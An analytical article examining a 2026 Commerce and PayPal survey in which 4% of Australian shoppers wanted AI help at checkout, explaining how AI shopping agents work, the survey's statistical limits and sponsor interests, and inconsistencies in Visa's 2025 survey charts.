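# The 2026 survey finding that 4% of Australian shoppers want AI help at checkout

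## How an AI tool can take part in an online purchase

Agentic commerce is the industry's name for shopping in which software does some or all of the steps that shoppers used to do by hand. The software, called an AI shopping agent, can search for products, compare them and, if the user allows it, buy them. PayPal's *What is agentic commerce?*, a guide for shoppers from a company that sells such services, contrasts agents, which work through the steps towards a goal they are given, with older shop chatbots, which answer one question, such as one about the returns policy, and then wait for the next.

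Australians seem keener on using AI in the early steps of a purchase than at payment. *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 online shoppers by PayPal and the software company Commerce, in which 63% were interested in trying an AI shopping tool and 4% wanted AI help at the point of payment. "Help" at that point can mean quite different things, so what those 4% wanted depends on how the word is understood.

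### One pair of shoes, from search to return

Suppose a shopper in Brisbane wants running shoes and ends up paying A$180 for a pair.

The purchase starts with discovery, or finding out what there is to buy. Without AI, the shopper types "running shoes" into a search engine and opens a dozen tabs. With an AI tool, the shopper describes the need instead: wide feet, a first five-kilometre race, nothing over A$200. PayPal advises people to state the purpose as well as the product, because an agent that knows about the race can look for durable shoes that suit a beginner. The tool then searches the web and shops' product databases for pairs that fit. People already use AI a good deal for this. IBM's *Own the agentic commerce experience*, which draws on a survey of more than 18,000 consumers in several countries, puts the share who research products with AI at 41%, against 26% who use it to weigh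 up trade-offs and 26% who use it to track orders. (IBM sells AI services to retailers.)

The tool next compares the products. It can read prices faster than a person can, but weighing one merit against another is harder. In an example from PayPal, an agent picks a $180 bag with free overnight delivery over a $150 bag that takes two weeks to arrive. That choice is right only if the shopper needs the bag soon, so a useful tool has to find out what the shopper cares about. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes a demonstration, run by Google on a task it chose, in which the Gemini assistant compared phone chargers, asked the user about wattage and colour, and found a discount code worth $10.

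The agent then adds the shoes to a basket. This step is often hard for software, because an agent that works from a picture of the page has to guess which part is the "add to cart" button. Shopify, whose software runs a large number of online shops, has adopted a proposed web standard called WebMCP so that agents don't have to guess. McSaveney (2026) explains in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* that a website using WebMCP publishes a short list of named actions, and an agent in the shopper's browser calls the action it needs. Google, whose engineers drafted WebMCP with engineers at Microsoft, has also built its own basket, which holds goods from several retailers at once. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google expands commerce tools across Gemini & YouTube*, the shopper can pay for the goods with Google Pay or transfer them to the shop's own site.

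The 4% figure concerns checkout, the stage between filling the basket and completing the payment. This is when the shopper gives a delivery address, chooses a shipping option, enters any discount code and card details, and places the order.

The last steps are delivery and any return. PayPal's guide says an agent can track parcels, handle returns and watch for later price cuts that might earn a refund. Google promises less for its "agentic checkout" feature, which is open only to shoppers in the United States. Its help page tells buyers to contact the shop if they received the wrong item, their parcel is late or they want to send something back.

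### Three kinds of help at checkout

The phrase "AI checkout" can mean that an AI tool fills in forms, places an order that the shopper approves, or buys on its own within limits. These differ in how much the shopper knows about the order when agreeing to it.

An AI tool has the least involvement in a purchase when it only fills in the checkout form. It enters the address, picks standard shipping and tries a discount code, then leaves the shopper to pay. Web browsers have filled in addresses and card numbers for years, though people don't generally call that AI. The Buy button that Google now places beside some products in its chatbots is similar, although it looks more novel. The shopper presses it and pays through Google Pay, using a card and delivery details that Google already holds. The button reduces typing and moves the payment from the shop's website to Google's, but the shopper still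 decides whether to buy and makes the payment.

With an approved order, the agent prepares the whole purchase but places the order only after the shopper has seen the shoes, the size, the shop and the total of A$180, and agreed. This step is called a purchase confirmation. Shopify's checkout rules are one example. An agent may change the address or the shipping option and apply a discount code, but it may not alter what is in the order once it has reached checkout, and it cannot enter a new card. It can pay with a card that the shopper has already saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's payment wallet; otherwise the shopper chooses the payment method. Before placing the order, the agent must show the shopper the current order and total and get permission. McSaveney also reports a Shopify trial in which an agent using the named actions finished all 60 checkouts in about ten seconds each. An agent clicking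 through the page as a person would took nearly three times as long and failed four times. Shopify ran the trial on test shops it had set up itself, so it is weak evidence about messier shops elsewhere.

A shopper's approval can carry a price condition, which protects them if the price rises in the short gap before the purchase. With Google's US-only feature, the shopper confirms a total, and the agent then goes to the shop's website and buys only if the final price is the same or lower. If a shopper confirmed A$180, the agent would buy the shoes at A$175 but not at A$185.

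An AI agent can also buy alone within limits the shopper sets in advance. For example, a shopper might tell it to buy a particular shoe in their size when the price drops below A$150, from any shop that delivers within a week. The agent may act on that permission days later. PayPal's guide describes agents with prior permission completing purchases without approval of each step, and it recommends providers that let people set spending limits or require a final "yes". A spending limit caps the possible loss, but unlike a final "yes", it doesn't let the shopper stop the agent from buying the wrong shoe.

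A product can fall into more than one category. Gemini's task mode, which carries out errands for its user, lets people set a hard spending cap beforehand, which suggests that it buys on its own. But *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) notes Google's admission that the agent sometimes hands the final click back to the user. Survey respondents asked about "AI at checkout" could be picturing any of these categories. Someone who would never let software buy shoes unattended may have no objection to a form that fills itself in.

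### An ordinary card payment

Whichever kind of help the shopper accepts, the payment usually works as card payments did before AI agents existed. When the shopper presses the button to pay, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its payment provider, the company that handles its card payments. The provider passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to the bank that issued the shopper's card. The bank checks that the card is valid, that the account has A$180 or enough credit, and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. If the bank suspects fraud, it may ask the shopper to confirm the purchase with a code or in the banking app, a check called 3D Secure. The bank's decision goes back through the network and the provider to the shop, normally within seconds. If the bank approves the payment, the shop confirms the order at once but receives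 the money later.

An ordinary payment request includes the card, the amount and the shop, but not whether a person or a program chose the item. The most obvious obstacle for an agent is the extra identity check, which is meant to confirm that the cardholder is present. On Shopify, the agent has to hand that step back to the human. Card networks have begun to offer payment tokens for agents, which replace the card number and can be limited to one agent, shop or amount. Not every AI checkout uses them. Google lists ordinary card numbers stored in Google Wallet as the supported form of payment for the Buy button in its chatbots.

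### Who offers these tools, and which of them reached Australia

Several kinds of company want to host the purchase. Chatbot makers are the most visible: Google, Meta, OpenAI with ChatGPT, and Perplexity, whose AI search engine has offered checkout to subscribers in the United States. Some firms build web browsers that also act as agents, and payment companies such as PayPal and Stripe supply the digital wallet. Among retail platforms, Shopify opens its clients' checkouts to other companies' agents, while Amazon has tested its own agent, which buys from other brands' websites without the customer leaving the Amazon app (Higgins, 2025, *If the algorithm is the customer*).

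An AI tool that is available in a country may still fail at a particular shop, because shops can block it. On 21 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new agent, from its store, saying that an unauthorised agent breached its conditions of use. Shopify announced a partnership with Muse the same day. A shop that wants agents' orders can also block them by accident. McSaveney cites a report that the American retailer Walmart, a Muse partner, was stopping the agent at a button meant to prove that the visitor is human.

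The Buy button came first in Australia, launching in June 2026 for single-item purchases in Google Search, AI Mode (the chatbot version of the search engine) and the Gemini app, as Kelly (2026) reported in *The Iconic, Kogan test Google's agentic AI checkout*. Kogan, The Iconic, Adore Beauty, Bunnings and Petbarn were the first retailers to try it. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* that AI Mode checkout was open to users in those three countries by 1 December. The feature is still limited to selected merchants, according to Google's help page, and the shop, not Google, remains the seller.

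Meta's Muse arrived in November. Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget* names nine local partners, including Kogan, the cosmetics chain MECCA and the stationery chain Officeworks, though Meta said some partner features would come after the launch. Muse can find products from shops that use Shopify and take them through checkout, but Meta says the user must approve every purchase. One way to pay is a single-use virtual card from Stripe, limited to the amount the user has approved.

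Australians could certainly use Gemini's task mode to search for and compare products, but it is unclear whether they could let it pay. Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced on 17 November that the mode was now free in six countries, including Australia, with further features starting in the United States. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, says that the mode can make purchases. But Rijo points out that Google's announcement did not name any country for payments. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, found that the Google Wallet page where people review Gemini's purchases worked only with a US payment profile.

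In December 2026, an Australian buying running shoes could press Buy inside a Google chatbot, or approve an order that Muse had prepared, if the shop took part. Neither tool buys without the shopper's approval. Both reached Australia after Commerce and PayPal surveyed 1,000 shoppers in March and April, so those shoppers could not yet have used either tool there when they answered.

### What a survey answer can tell

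Most of the evidence about Australians and AI checkout consists of stated preferences, meaning what people say they want or would do rather than what they have been observed doing. Stated preferences often differ from behaviour, in both directions. People express interest in new gadgets that they never try, because saying yes in a survey commits them to nothing. They also turn down products they can't picture, then use them without much thought once they are available and work. Answers about an unfamiliar product are especially likely to differ from behaviour, because each respondent has to imagine the product before judging it.

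Chance is a separate problem. A survey of 1,000 people stands in for millions, and another 1,000 would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error measures that wobble: it is the range within which a random sample's figure would usually fall around the true one, where "usually" conventionally means 95 times in 100. For a share p in a sample of n people, the margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

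In a sample of 1,000 people, the 4% represents about 40 respondents and has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the true share plausibly lies between 2.8% and 5.2%. For the 63% who were interested in an AI shopping tool, the margin is about 3 points, giving a range of 60% to 66%. Chance differences in who was sampled are far too small to explain the gap between the two figures. Margins are much larger for small groups. Among 100 respondents, a figure of 63% would have a margin of more than 9 points.

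The formula for the margin of error assumes that everyone in the population had the same chance of being picked. Online surveys commonly draw on people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, and who may well be more comfortable with technology than other people. Surveying more of them reduces the margin of error, but it doesn't make the sample more representative or fix a question that people interpret differently.

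## The June 2026 survey by Commerce and PayPal

Logica Research ran the survey online in March and April 2026 for Commerce and PayPal. The firm specialises in research for banks, payments companies and other financial businesses, according to *Logica Research*, its entry in Greenbook's directory of research suppliers. It questioned 1,000 people each in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents had to be at least 18 and to have bought something online in the previous month, according to Commerce's main press release, *Two-Thirds of Consumers Are Ready to Try Agentic Shopping* (2026).

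The purchase condition leaves out everyone who shops only in stores and most people who buy online once or twice a year. These people are probably less interested in AI shopping tools than regular online buyers, so the 63% figure is likely to overstate interest among Australians as a whole.

The release also doesn't explain how Logica found its respondents, whether it set quotas for age or region, or whether it weighted the answers. Tarre calls the respondents "randomly selected", but Commerce describes the method only as an online survey. Picking at random from a panel of volunteers would not produce a random sample of Australian shoppers, so the margins of error below are a best case.

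### The Australian answers beside the American and British ones

The main release gives figures for all three countries, and Commerce's *Survey of UK online shoppers finds adoption of agentic shopping hindered* (2026) adds detail on the UK. Two of the Australian figures, including the 4%, appear instead in the trade press, in Tarre's article and AdNews' *Australian shoppers want agentic AI* (2026).

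| Answer | Australia | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in trying an agentic shopping tool | 63% | 67% | 64% |
| Use AI in daily life | 57% | 66% | 62% |
| Already use AI tools when shopping | 20% | 28% | 21% |
| Users who spend less time looking for products | 53% | 50% | 54% |
| Non-users who may try, or plan to try, such tools within a year | 57% | no figure | 62% |
| Want AI tools to help with shopping in some way in future | 79% | 81% | 70% |
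| Expect payment security at least as good as today's | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Want AI help at checkout | 4% | no figure | no figure |

Interest hardly differs between Australia and the United States. The gap is about 4 points, which chance alone could produce between two random samples of 1,000 when the figures are near 65%. The gap in actual use is too large for chance to explain, with 28% of Americans already shopping with AI tools compared with 20% of Australians. The British answers on future help are unusual, because Australians use AI for shopping about as much as the British do but want future help about as much as Americans do. The releases don't give a reason for this difference.

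Two of the Australian percentages describe only part of the sample. One is the 53% who save time, which is a share of the roughly 200 respondents who already shop with AI, or about 106 people. The margin of error is about 7 points, which puts the true share between 46% and 60%, so it is uncertain whether most users save time. Commerce's main release lists the 53% among findings about Australian consumers without mentioning that it covers only users. Tarre and AdNews both make that clear. The time-savers make up about 11% of all 1,000 respondents. Current users are also a favourable group to ask, because people who found an AI tool slow may have stopped using it.

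The 57% who may try AI shopping tools within a year are a share of the 800 or so non-users, or about 456 people. Adding the 200 existing users gives 656 people, or 66% of the sample, who either shop with AI already or may soon start. That is close to the 63% who were interested in an agentic tool, which suggests that respondents answered the two questions in a consistent way. The British figures fit together similarly: 210 users and about 490 non-users who plan to try the tools make 70% of the sample, the same share as want AI help in future. (The Australian articles have "may try" where the British release has "plan to try". If Logica asked the same question in both countries, one of those phrases is wrong, and "may" commits a person to a good deal less.)

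The 79% security figure is not very informative, because few people would tell a survey that they expect a new way of paying to be less safe than the old one. Any new payment product might get a similar result.

### Interested in a tool that buys, but not in help at checkout

Commerce defines agentic shopping tools as assistants that can research products, compare options and "make purchases on a shopper's behalf". Of the 1,000 Australians surveyed, 630 were interested in trying such a tool, but only about 40 wanted AI help at checkout. Even if all 40 were among the 630, about 590 people were interested in a tool that can make purchases but did not ask for AI help at checkout.

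The 4% figure does not appear in the main release, which says only that shoppers in all three countries "primarily" want AI during research and comparison "rather than during checkout". The Australian trade press made the figure public. Tarre and AdNews quote the same remarks by Shannon Ingrey, who runs Commerce's Asia-Pacific business, so both probably worked from one Australian press release, and their agreement does not independently confirm the figure.

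Commerce offers a longer report for download, but neither its press releases nor the news coverage includes the question that produced the 4%. The figure's meaning depends on that question, especially on whether people could give more than one answer.

If Logica asked shoppers to pick the one stage where they would most like AI to help, the 4% would be the share who put checkout first. A shopper who would happily let an agent fill in their address and card details, but would find a price comparison more useful, would not be counted in the 4%. For example, if 400 of the 1,000 shoppers would accept AI help at checkout, but 360 of them cared more about help at an earlier stage, only 40 would pick checkout. The survey would then report 4%, although 40% were willing to accept help there.

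If respondents could tick as many stages as they liked from a list, the result would be much stronger evidence of reluctance, because 960 out of 1,000 left "checkout" blank when ticking it would not have limited their other choices. It would also make the 63% hard to take at face value, since more than nine in ten of the people interested in a tool that can buy would not have asked for help with buying. Even so, a blank box is weaker evidence than a refusal, because people tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would agree to if asked about each in turn.

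The published evidence doesn't show which format Logica used. The survey allowed several answers to some questions, since the four worries that British shoppers named most often add up to 143%, which would be impossible if each person could pick only one. But a questionnaire can mix formats. The sponsors describe the result in terms of ranking. Marxuach (2026), in *What 3,000 Consumers Told Us About the Future of AI Shopping*, a post on the website of Commerce's shop software, BigCommerce, writes that people in every country "overwhelmingly preferred" help with discovery and research to help at checkout. That wording fits a single choice a little better, and a single choice would also remove most of the conflict with the 63%. A single choice therefore seems slightly more likely, but a marketing writer could use the same words if people had ticked several answers and far fewer had ticked checkout.

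The word "help" is also ambiguous, since a respondent could have pictured anything from a form that fills itself in to an agent that buys on its own. People with strong reservations about AI shopping can still say yes to broad questions about it. Clutch, a website that lists and reviews business-service firms, found that 77% of consumers were open to certain agentic commerce features and 95% reported concerns about AI-assisted purchasing, so most of those open to the features had concerns too.

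The 63% is also hard to interpret because the press releases include "make purchases" in their definition of the tools but don't show what respondents read before they answered. Marxuach describes the same tools in weaker terms, as assistants that discover products, compare alternatives, monitor prices and assist "throughout the entire buying journey". A respondent who read something like that might not have pictured software paying for anything. Even someone who read the press-release definition could want to try the tool without wanting to use every feature, and "interested in trying" is easy to agree to. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce*, which draws on a 2025 survey, reports that 44% of Australians were likely to use an AI agent.

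Another possible explanation for the 4%, unrelated to trust, is that shoppers need the least help at checkout. Anyone with a saved card and address can finish it in a few taps, while comparing running shoes can take an evening. The reasons British shoppers gave for wanting AI are consistent with this. In Commerce's UK release, 31% wanted it to make the cheapest retailer easier to find, 28% wanted it to find every promotion and discount, and 23% wanted an alert when a product was cheaper elsewhere. Most of this work comes before payment. Discounts are a partial exception because shoppers enter discount codes at checkout, so someone who wants an AI tool to find and apply codes does want help there, even if they would never describe it as "AI help at checkout".

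### How the findings changed on their way into the news

Some outlets copied the sponsors' text. Retail Times, a British trade site, reprinted the UK release almost word for word. Others paraphrased, mostly making shoppers sound keener than the releases did.

The clearest case is the 79% of Australians who, in Commerce's main release, would like AI to assist them "in some way" when they shop online in future. Tarre and AdNews both gave this as 79% who want AI to play "a greater role". The two versions mean the same for somebody who doesn't shop with AI now, since any help would be a greater role. They can differ for the 200 or so existing users, who may want to carry on as they are. If none of those users wanted more help than they already had, the share wanting a greater role could be as low as 59%. The new phrase also suggests people ready to hand over more of their shopping, whereas "in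 some way" covers a shopper who wants only a price alert. Some of the help people wanted must be modest, because 79% wanted help and 63% were interested in an agentic tool, so at least 16% of the sample wanted some help from AI without being interested in trying such a tool.

The wording shifted in a similar way in Britain. The UK release reports that 64% were "interested in trying" agentic tools, while Rolfe's *UK Shoppers embrace AI-assisted commerce insights* reports that 64% "would be willing to use" them. A person can be curious about a product and still decide not to use it.

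The sources also differ slightly on which stage the 4% applies to. AdNews has "AI assistance at checkout", while Tarre's opening figures refer to "the point of payment". A shopper might welcome AI help with the address and shipping option but refuse it for the card details. If the survey asked only about payment, the 4% doesn't measure demand for AI help in the rest of checkout.

The most serious gap is that none of the releases or articles gives the Australian percentage for research or comparison, although the sponsors and the press all report that shoppers prefer AI help at those stages. The 63% measures interest in a whole tool, not a single stage, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4%, though readers naturally set them side by side because they are the two figures available. The proper comparison for the 4% is the share who wanted help comparing products, asked in the same question.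 If that share was 70%, Australians wanted AI help far more before checkout than at it. If the question allowed one answer and responses were spread over six or seven stages, comparison might have ranked first with only 25%, and the contrast would be much smaller.

Tarre's headline describes Australians as "embracing" AI shopping tools, when only one in five used them. Tarre is more careful in the article itself, pointing out that more Australians are interested in the tools than use them.

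### What shoppers were worried about

Only the British release gives percentages for people's fears. In Britain, 43% of respondents worried that an AI tool would buy something without their approval, 39% about breaches of their bank account's security, 32% about the tool buying the wrong product and 29% about privacy violations or leaks of personal data. Commerce lists unauthorised purchases, bank account breaches and the security of personal data among the leading barriers in Australia, but gives no figures. Applying the British percentages to Australia is a guess, but a reasonable one, because interest and current use were similar in the two countries.

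The most common worry is that an agent will act alone. A purchase confirmation addresses this directly, and shoppers seem to recognise that. It was the feature most likely to make British respondents willing to use the tools, and it ranked among the most important features across all three countries, along with fraud protection and strong payment security. Marxuach adds the ability to cancel a purchase without penalty.

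A shopper who fears unapproved purchases may therefore have no quarrel with AI at checkout as such. Sharon Gee, a senior vice president at Commerce, put the finding in those terms in the main release: consumers "aren't ready to trust agents as an autonomous buyer". That is a narrower claim than the one in the Australian headlines, and the evidence supports it better. It may even go too far for some shoppers, because 57% of the British sample did not name purchases without approval as a concern. (Some of them may have had no interest in the tools and so no reason to worry about them.)

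A confirmation step doesn't protect card details from thieves, so the 39% who worried about their bank accounts could object even to a tool that only fills in forms. It does offer some protection against buying the wrong product. A shopper will spot the wrong size on a confirmation screen, but won't find out that a shoe is a poor fit for wide feet until it arrives.

People also had doubts about the advice. In the UK, one in five of those who didn't use AI for shopping questioned the accuracy of the tools' information. About 55% of British respondents thought it important that sponsored content be easy to identify, and 46% believed that brands and retailers shouldn't be able to pay for preferential treatment. These concerns apply to the research stage, where shoppers supposedly welcome AI, so the difference in trust between research and checkout is less clear than reported.

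In the United States, the most common reason for resisting AI when shopping, at 49%, was that people enjoy shopping, rather than fear. Better security would not persuade these shoppers. Commerce published the figure in its main release but built the release's argument around trust, which it and PayPal can sell.

### What the sponsors sell

Commerce is a software company in Austin, Texas, with an office in Sydney. Its customers are retailers and other businesses that sell online. One of its products, BigCommerce, runs their online shops, and another, Feedonomics, organises their product data and sends it to marketplaces, search engines and AI tools. In Commerce's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), chief executive Travis Hess told shareholders that a brand whose product data isn't structured for AI systems is "invisible" to them, and called Feedonomics "our edge".

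A survey in which shoppers want AI to research and compare products is therefore a good advertisement for Commerce. Ingrey said that Australians are "not ready to let [AI] shop for them just yet", and that this is "a big opportunity" for retailers, provided that their product data is rich enough for AI to compare and recommend their products. Marxuach's post gives merchants much the same advice and ends by inviting them to request a demonstration of the software.

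Commerce had given this advice before it had these results. An earlier Commerce survey of 1,000 consumers across the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand found that AI was gaining young shoppers' trust. In a statement accompanying that survey, a Commerce manager said that brands which "show up inside AI-driven platforms" would win customers' loyalty. Since Commerce drew the same lesson from different surveys, its advice probably reflects its product range more than the survey answers.

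PayPal provides a digital wallet to shoppers and payment services to shops. It has also moved into the earlier stages of shopping with Store Sync, which connects a shop's catalogue, stock and order system to AI tools. PYMNTS's *BigCommerce Bets on Agentic Commerce With Expanded PayPal Pact* reports that BigCommerce was adding Store Sync in late April 2026, about the time Logica finished its interviews. PayPal therefore gains if shoppers use AI for research, and also if they insist on a payment company they know.

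The two sponsors also do business with each other. On 6 May, seven weeks before the survey came out, Commerce (2026) announced that BigCommerce Payments by PayPal, a payment service built into its shop software, was open to merchants in the United States. In its annual filing for 2025, Commerce listed PayPal, Google and Stripe among the partners that generate significant revenue for it. It also said that some of its partners pay it a share of what they earn from joint customers.

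The finding about trust suits PayPal best. Tarre reports that 45% of Australians expected technology companies such as Google and Apple to be the first to launch agentic shopping tools, while 38% trusted payment providers "such as PayPal" most to deliver them safely. Tarre concludes that shoppers saw payment providers as the safer option, but the two percentages can't show that because they come from different questions. Comparing trust requires the share who trusted technology companies most, which is not in the releases or the articles. The other 62% of Australians did not name payment providers as the most trusted.

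Whether 38% is impressive depends on which answers respondents could choose from. Commerce's UK release lists four kinds of company: technology firms, online payment providers such as PayPal, marketplaces such as Amazon, and traditional payment providers such as Visa. If Australians chose among the same four, an even split would have given each 25%, and 38% would be a real lead for PayPal's category. If the 38% combines both kinds of payment provider, an even split would have given them 50% together, and 38% would be rather poor. In Britain and the United States, trust was "balanced" between the four. Marxuach, summing up all three countries, writes that consumers haven't settled on any one type of company. The Australian result may reflect a true national difference, but it is also the result PayPal would have most reason to highlight in its Australian publicity.

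### Reasons to take the data seriously anyway

None of this means the sponsors invented or distorted the answers. They used an outside research firm and published the dates, sample sizes and conditions for taking part, enough to calculate most of the margins of error given here.

Several results are also awkward for Commerce and PayPal, which both want shoppers to pay through AI tools. Hess wrote to shareholders that retailers including the clothing chain Pacsun already benefit, through the PayPal integration, from "agentic checkout within Perplexity". A sponsor trying to promote this business would be unlikely to report that 4% of Australians want AI help at checkout, that only a fifth shop with AI at all, or that half of the resistant Americans simply like shopping. But a company that sells secure payments can also use shoppers' nervousness as a sales argument, and the main release left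 out the 4% figure. Still, companies have more reason to exaggerate demand for their products than to understate it, which makes the low figures more credible than the high ones.

According to Commerce, people in all three national samples wanted AI for research much more than for checkout. Three samples of 1,000 would be very unlikely to show this pattern by chance. But Logica presumably asked each sample the same questions, and a question that made checkout look unpopular in Australia would have done the same in Britain and the United States.

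## Visa's 2025 survey of 1,600 Australians

In 2025 the card network Visa asked 1,600 Australians which parts of an online purchase they would hand to an AI agent. It found that 62% of those who check out online would let an agent take over checkout. In the survey Tarre reported, only 4% of shoppers wanted AI help at checkout. Visa's 62% is uncertain because its charts are inconsistent, but every plausible way of reconciling them gives a figure well above 4%.

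Visa ran the 15-minute survey on AYTM, an online research platform, and put similar questions to 1,600 Americans and 500 New Zealanders. Respondents had to be aged 18 to 65, shop online at least monthly and hold a debit or credit card. Visa calls the samples nationally representative, but they can only represent people who meet those conditions. The Australian respondents were probably more at ease with AI than the average Australian adult, because none were over 65 and 80% had used an AI chatbot in the previous three months.

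Respondents watched a video of an AI agent helping to buy a birthday gift, electronics, groceries and travel. About 400 Australians then answered detailed questions about each of these four categories. They said which steps they already do online, such as using a search engine or entering payment details, and which of those the agent would replace. Naming the steps makes the answers more specific than a general question about "help at checkout".

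### How the replacement rate works

The replacement rate (Visa calls it the "substitution rate") is the share of people who now do a step online who would let an AI agent do it for them. It excludes people who do the step only in person. The last column multiplies this rate by the share of respondents who do the step online to give a share of all respondents.

| Stage | Australians who do it online | Replacement rate | Share of all respondents |
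|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 92% | 74% | 68% |
| Evaluation | 88% | 70% | 62% |
| Cart and checkout | 90% | 62% | 56% |
| After purchase | 86% | 66% | 57% |

On these figures Australians are somewhat less willing to hand over checkout than discovery, but the gap is only 12 points.

Visa's "cart and checkout" stage is broader than checkout in the usual sense because it includes putting goods in the basket. It also covers giving an address, entering discount codes, using memberships, pressing a "buy it now" button and entering payment details. Someone might let an agent fill a basket but prefer to make the payment themselves, so the payment step is a better comparison with the 4%.

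Of the 401 Australians who answered about birthday gifts, 57% (about 229 people) enter payment details online. Of those, 47% (about 107 people) would let the agent replace that step. That is 27% of everyone asked about gifts, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The 27% includes none of the 43% who didn't report entering payment details, perhaps because a shop or browser has their card saved. Some of them would presumably let an agent pay too.

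The word "replace" doesn't specify how much control the shopper keeps. Visa says it aimed to measure where AI tools "replace or augment human decisions", but replacing a decision is different from augmenting one. Someone who would let an agent enter card details may still expect to confirm the purchase. Visa seems to expect this too. In its article for retailers, *What happens when AI becomes the shopper?*, a shopper asks an agent for a return flight from Melbourne to Hobart for under $300, and the agent books it only after she gives final approval. The survey therefore can't show how many Australians would let an agent buy without their approval.

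### Charts that contradict each other

The appendix to Visa's report has summary charts, which give one replacement rate per stage, and detailed charts, which split the users of each step into "replace" and "not replace". The two sets are inconsistent. For electronics, the summary chart gives a replacement rate of 76% for discovery, but in the detailed chart, 24% of the people who use a search engine to discover electronics would let the agent replace it, and 76% would not.

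Visa printed summary rates for electronics, groceries and travel at each of the four stages. All twelve also equal the highest "not replace" share in the matching detailed chart. The overall discovery rate fits the same pattern. Among search-engine users, the shares who would *not* hand over discovery are 74% for gifts, 76% for electronics, 71% for groceries and 74% for travel. These average 74%, the same rate Visa reports for people who *would* hand it over.

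The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels in one set of charts. The appendix contains a small example of such a swap elsewhere. Both the Australian and the American charts show that 12% of electronics shoppers contact phone support. In the American chart, 62% of them would let an agent replace the call and 38% would not, while the Australian chart reverses these figures.

Visa's written comments suggest that the error is in the detailed charts. Beside the American discovery chart, Visa writes that search engines show a "strong replacement effect". As printed, search is the step people are least willing to hand over, both in Australia and in most of the American categories. If the labels are reversed, it is the step Australians are most willing to hand over. Another comment mentions lower replacement for birthday gifts after purchase. Reversing the labels also makes this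 true of the Australian figures for parcel tracking, the most common step at that stage. As printed, those figures show higher replacement for gifts (50%) than for the other categories (32% to 39%).

The detailed labels also seem implausible. If they are right, Australians buying gifts are more willing to let an agent enter their payment details (47%) than to let it replace a search engine (26%). That would be hard to reconcile with the Commerce and PayPal survey, in which Australians seemed more comfortable with AI for research than for payment. Still, whoever wrote Visa's comments may have worked from the mislabelled charts and repeated the error.

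Even if the summary rates are labelled correctly, they are probably too high. Visa's note says each rate is for the "top digital action" in its stage, which a reader would take to mean the most common one, but Visa often seems to have used the action with the highest rate instead. For example, the 69% for electronics checkout matches the rate for memberships, which only 30% of respondents use. The rate for adding goods to the basket, the most common action, is 64%.

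Another problem is that all 16 category rates Visa printed for Australia, covering four stages in four categories, are identical to the American ones. Even if opinion in the two countries were exactly the same, two samples of about 400 would produce the same rounded percentage only about one time in eight, so 16 matches can't be chance. Someone must have copied one country's figures into the other's charts.

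The copying extends to many of the detailed charts. The payment figures for electronics, groceries and travel are the same in both countries. Only the gift figures differ, so gifts are the safest category to rely on for Australia. For gifts, 57% of Australians and 63% of Americans enter or confirm payment online. The shared figures may originally have been Australian, because the American electronics chart has a garbled entry for online marketplaces, in which 47% would replace the step and 37% would not. Those numbers make sense in the Australian chart, where 47% use online marketplaces and 37% of those users would replace them.

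Smaller errors also make the appendix seem carelessly assembled. The four Australian checkout rates average 63.5%, not the 62% Visa gives, and the rates for the stage after purchase average 68.5%, not 66%. New Zealand's four overall rates are the same as its rates for birthday gifts.

### Checkout under both readings

Nobody outside Visa can be sure which labels are wrong, so the checkout result has to be calculated both ways. If the summary chart's labels are correct, the replacement rate for the whole stage is 62%, and 56% of all respondents would hand over cart and checkout. If those labels are reversed, the rate is 38%, and the share of all respondents is about 34%.

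The figures are lower for the payment step. The last two columns show the share of all respondents in each category who would let an agent enter their payment details.

| Category | Enter payment details online | Of those, "replace" as printed | Share of all, labels as printed | Share of all, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday gifts | 57% | 47% | 27% | 30% |
| Electronics | 57% | 38% | 22% | 35% |
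| Groceries | 51% | 44% | 22% | 29% |
| Travel | 55% | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The average is about 24% with the labels as printed and 31% with them reversed. The difference is small because opinion on payment was fairly evenly divided. The mislabelling affects the discovery figures far more, changing 26% to 74%.

The lowest figure in the table, 22%, is still more than five times the 4% in the 2026 survey, a gap too large to be due to chance. A reasonable estimate from Visa's data is that between a fifth and a third of Australian online shoppers who had watched a video of an AI agent would let one enter their payment details. The 62% is a poor estimate of this share because it covers other steps and excludes people who don't check out online.

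### Worries, data and card numbers

Australians' most common worry about the agent in the video was data security, at 52%, followed by privacy at 44%. Forty percent worried about the reliability of the service, the same share about the accuracy of purchases, and 35% about a lack of control over the shopping process. A quarter worried that the agent wouldn't clearly label paid recommendations, and 19% worried that they wouldn't be able to return goods. Only 6% had none of the listed concerns.

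The main text of Visa's report misstates some of these results. It names purchase accuracy as Australians' top concern, although accuracy came 12 percentage points behind data security. It also says about 50% of people across the three countries fear "decisions made without me", while a table on the same page puts concern about control at 36%. The appendix is a more reliable source for whether Australians mainly fear losing control or receiving the wrong product.

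In the survey, 58% of Australians said it was "very important" to be able to control or delete the data the agent uses, and 28% said it was "important". Yet about half would be at least somewhat likely to use the agent without that control, with 28% extremely or very likely and 22% somewhat likely. The remaining 51% would be not very or not at all likely to use it.

In its article for retailers, Visa presents these answers more strongly, claiming that 80% of New Zealanders would stop using an agent if they couldn't control their data. The appendix shows that 57% were unlikely to use such an agent. The total gets close to 80% only if it includes the 22% who were "somewhat likely" to use one.

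On sharing personal details with the company that runs the agent, Australians were more guarded:

| Information | Australians willing to share it |
|---|---|
| Name, email and phone number | 44% |
| Home address | 40% |
| Transaction history | 25% |
| Debit card number | 24% |
| Credit card number | 20% |
| Bank account number | 16% |
| None of the listed items | 22% |

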